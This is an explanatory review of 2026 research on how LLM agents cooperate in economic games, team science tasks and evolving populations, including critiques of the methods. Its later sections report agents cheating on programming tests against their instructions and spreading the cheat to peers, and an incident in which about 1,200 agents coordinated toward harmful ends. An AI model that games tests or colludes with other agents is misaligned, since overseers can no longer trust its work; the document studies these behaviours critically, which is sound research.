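In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) compared 41 openly available models in six games and a team task. In the games, ten copies of the same model played in two groups of five. Four of the games were a public goods game, a collective-risk game, and two versions of a common-pool game, one with the option to punish and one without.

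The other two were coordination games. In the weakest-link game, each agent picks an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort anyone picked, minus its own. In the O-Ring game, each agent draws 0 to 10 units from a shared pool, losing 1 point per unit, and puts them into its team's production. The inputs multiply, so a team produces nothing if any member contributes nothing. If both teams produce enough, every agent gets 20 points. The best joint plan is for everyone to draw 6.

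In the team task, four small teams of agents shared one budget and analysed a dataset in sequence, from cleaning the data to writing a report. The data were synthetic, so the researchers knew the right answers. GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. There were 17,388 runs in all.

The table shows how the grades differed for a model one standard deviation higher on each game measure. The analysis controlled for three ability tests, model size and whether the model was a reasoning model.

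| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective risk: contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring: units drawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common pool: units taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Common pool with punishment: units taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods: contribution to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

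All these links except the +0.043 are statistically significant, but they don't show that cooperative models generally write better reports. Outside the O-Ring game, more cooperative play went with better grades in six of the 14 significant links and worse grades in eight. For example, models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

The two largest figures are probably a side effect of the method. The common-pool games differ only in the option to punish, so a model that takes a lot in one probably does so in the other. A regression can't easily separate the effects of two such similar measures and can give them large coefficients with opposite signs. For a model one standard deviation higher on both, the quality figures mostly cancel, leaving +0.13.

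Only the O-Ring measure is linked in the same direction to all three grades, and its meaning is unclear. Kumar and colleagues explain the link in terms of disengaged teams and models that "withdraw from joint processes". But in this game, the units an agent withdraws are its contribution to production, so a disengaged agent would withdraw none. Since the best amount is 6, a high average could mean that agents were doing their part or that they were withdrawing too much. The distance from 6 would be a more useful measure.

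### What else could explain the link

Larger models played closer to the group's best outcome, so general ability is an obvious alternative explanation for the result. The ability tests address part of this concern, but a model's skill with tools or long tasks could still affect both the games and the reports. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe their result as a predictive association, not a causal one.

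The evidence is also weaker than the number of runs suggests. Each model has only one set of game scores, so the comparison has only 41 models from twelve families, and the analysis uses eleven measures to distinguish them. The published equation has no term for other differences between models, so repeated runs of one model count as independent evidence about the link between game scores and grades. This makes the margins of error too small. A stricter test would fit the equation to eleven families and predict the grades of the twelfth.

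The games' prompts contain hints and at least one mistake. The weakest-link prompt includes the statement "the best outcome for everyone is if all players choose 10", and models played close to the best outcome in 64% of cases. In the common pool game, where an agent gains by taking more, they played close to the best outcome in only 0.5% of cases. The printed public goods prompt gives the group size as eight, although each group had five members.

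Finally, agents in the science task had no private payoff, so they gained nothing by spending too much of the budget. This means the task tested thrift and teamwork rather than resistance to temptation. The science task was also a simulation, so the study links one simulation to another.

Kumar and colleagues propose the games as a quick way to screen models. About 20 simulations give a stable score and take about as long as three runs of the science task. A company that already knows which task it wants done may learn more from those three runs.

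### Larger groups

Most of the games in earlier sections had two to seven players, while a popular assistant may share a service with thousands of others. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, made large groups practical by having each model write its strategies in advance. The model described a strategy in words, then turned it into a short program that played all 20 rounds. The researchers collected 9,216 strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for public goods, collective risk and common pool games.

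Every prompt specified either a collective or a selfish strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". The study therefore shows what happens to cooperative and selfish instructions as groups grow, but it doesn't test unprompted cooperation.

Small groups were a poor guide to large ones. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies managed the common pool well whatever the mix of collective and selfish prompts. In groups of 64, they achieved only half of the possible welfare even when all the prompts were collective, measured on a scale from the lowest possible total payoff to the highest. Flint and colleagues likewise found that group size has nonlinear effects on agents' conventions, so a researcher can't safely predict how a large group will behave by assuming that the trend between two small groups continues in a straight line.

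More cooperation didn't always help. In this version of the collective-risk game, the group needs half its members to contribute, and any further contribution is wasted. Groups with only collective prompts contributed too much and did worse than mixed groups.

### When users copy what pays

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two kinds of prompt. In every generation, the users' agents played in random groups. Each user then looked at one other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and prompt if the other user had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs.

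| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective prompts, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective prompts, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

The researchers attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. A selfish agent usually earns more than the collective agents in its group, but a group of only collective agents can earn more than other groups, and users then copy its members. If half the users have collective prompts, about one in 16 random groups of four will be all collective. With groups of 64, this would almost never happen. *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026) also studies this mechanism.

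The return on contributing changed along with group size. In the public goods game, the program always doubled the pool and divided it among the whole group. A contributed point returned 0.5 points to the contributor in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the contributor's net loss on each point nearly doubled, from 0.5 to 0.97. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher would also need a version that keeps the contributor's return at 0.5.

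Group size also differs from population size. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, groups always had six members, but enlarging the population helped a model that contributed its share at moderate and high risk.

Willis and colleagues present their results as signs of risk rather than precise predictions. Their agents were anonymous and could not communicate, and the simulated users cared only about payoffs. Real users may stay with a familiar product or find it expensive to switch. The outcome also depended on how strongly users favoured higher-earning agents, although larger groups were more likely to have a poor outcome at every strength of preference tested.

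### Selection among prompts

Companies can also keep one model and replace its prompts. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, simulated this with 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that answered arithmetic questions. The simulation was not a cooperation game, but it included a control that any study of selection needs. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that precede each question. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a successful agent's.

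Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds in a market that fined wrong answers, but fell from 37% to 10% in one that charged for output length. The second market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, but agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Cooperation could fall in the same way if a company selects prompts for low cost or quick sales and cooperative agents happen to be slower.

In the control, the program removed agents and copied prompts at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, about half the rise in the first market, though with ten runs this was not statistically significant. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore have come from the rewriting itself, since a model asked to vary a prompt may tend to add instructions to work carefully.

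An earlier study of cooperation lacked this control. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) found that cooperation rose over ten generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents, but could not rule out a bias in how the models rewrote strategies. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, cooperation lasted for 100 generations among 50 GPT-4o agents with evolving prompts, but how stable it was depended heavily on which agents could interact.

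### Agents that copy their peers

Behavior can also spread among agents while they work, without anyone replacing them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

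When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted. In a separate experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had later reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

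Vaid considers whether an accepted cheat acts as permission or simply shows agents a method that works. There is evidence for both. When lone agents with no example to copy were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this. But most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, which is hard to explain by permission alone.

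Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But only six agents in each network, about 3% of those making their own choices, could see the planted cheater's code, so most of the first 11% can't have copied it. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to make 14% of agents cheat. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task as well as the neighbours.

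The behavior also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. This doesn't establish a general difference between developers, because in another 2026 study, which Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The same tendency can look like cooperation in a game where the first moves happen to be generous. Suppose every agent in a public goods game does whatever most of the others did in the previous round. The group's cooperation rate will soon be near 100% if most of them contribute at first, and near zero if most keep their points. Neither rate is evidence that the agents care about the group or understand the payoffs. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) describes a similar problem with apparent loyalty among eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups. After an agent's own group had persecuted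 it, a signal of the group's norm restored its apparent loyalty, while an apology from the offenders didn't.

The collective-risk game can separate imitation from a response to incentives. When partners are generous, a pure imitator gives more, while an agent responding to incentives gives less because further contributions are unnecessary. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna agents gave less as Huynh and colleagues added more overpaying Grok partners. With five such partners, Luna gave 10.5 units, about half its usual amount. But Luna readily copied cheats in Vaid's experiments, so an agent that doesn't imitate in one setting may still do so in another.

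### An incident without an experiment

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had set to work separately began helping one another, to harmful ends, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. This is evidence that agents can coordinate unprompted outside a designed game, but we can't use it to answer the questions that simulations are built to study.

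Nobody had designed the payoffs, so it is hard to tell whether an agent that helped another made a sacrifice, pursued its own task or copied the other agents.

There was no control condition either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that the agents that found one another were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Contact may have changed their behaviour, or it may have brought together agents that would have misbehaved anyway. A matching set of agents that could not contact one another would have helped to separate these explanations, as Vaid's lone agents did. There was also no human benchmark for how often a group would behave this way, because no people had done the same task under the same conditions.

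### What a forecast would need

Willis and colleagues give the example of many assistants sharing an online service that slows down for everyone if too many use it heavily. An operator who wants to use a simulation to forecast how often this will happen should predict something they can later observe, such as the number of overloaded hours per week, because a cooperation rate is too vague a target.

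The operator should give the simulated agents the same memory as the real ones, as well as the same models, prompts and tools. In one of Vaid's experiments, when an accepted cheat appeared earlier in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

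The mix of agents should match the expected users and include a few that behave badly, because a test of identical agents won't show how much harm one bad agent can do. In *Social Priors* (2026), a group of five unmodified agents kept a shared fishery going for all 12 months. When the researchers replaced one of them with a version trained to be antisocial, the fishery lasted only 3.7 months on average, and none of the 15 groups kept it going for the full year.

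If the operator can't simulate the full number of users, it should test several group sizes and check whether the result stops changing as the groups grow. At each size, it should use data from the real service to set how much users give up by holding back, so that the simulation doesn't exaggerate or hide the incentive to overuse the service. If users can switch models or prompts, the operator should include a rule for how they switch, estimated from real behaviour where possible, and run a control in which they switch at random.

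The operator then has to write down its forecast, with a margin of error, before seeing what happens. Vaid did this for each hypothesis, though the outcomes came from further experiments rather than deployments. The operator should also compare the forecast with simpler ones, such as last month's number of overloaded hours or a prediction based on the models' general ability. If the simulation predicts better than these across several services or periods that weren't used to build it, the operator has a reason to rely on it for similar cases. The operator should test it again when the model version changes or when agents can see more or less of one another's work.
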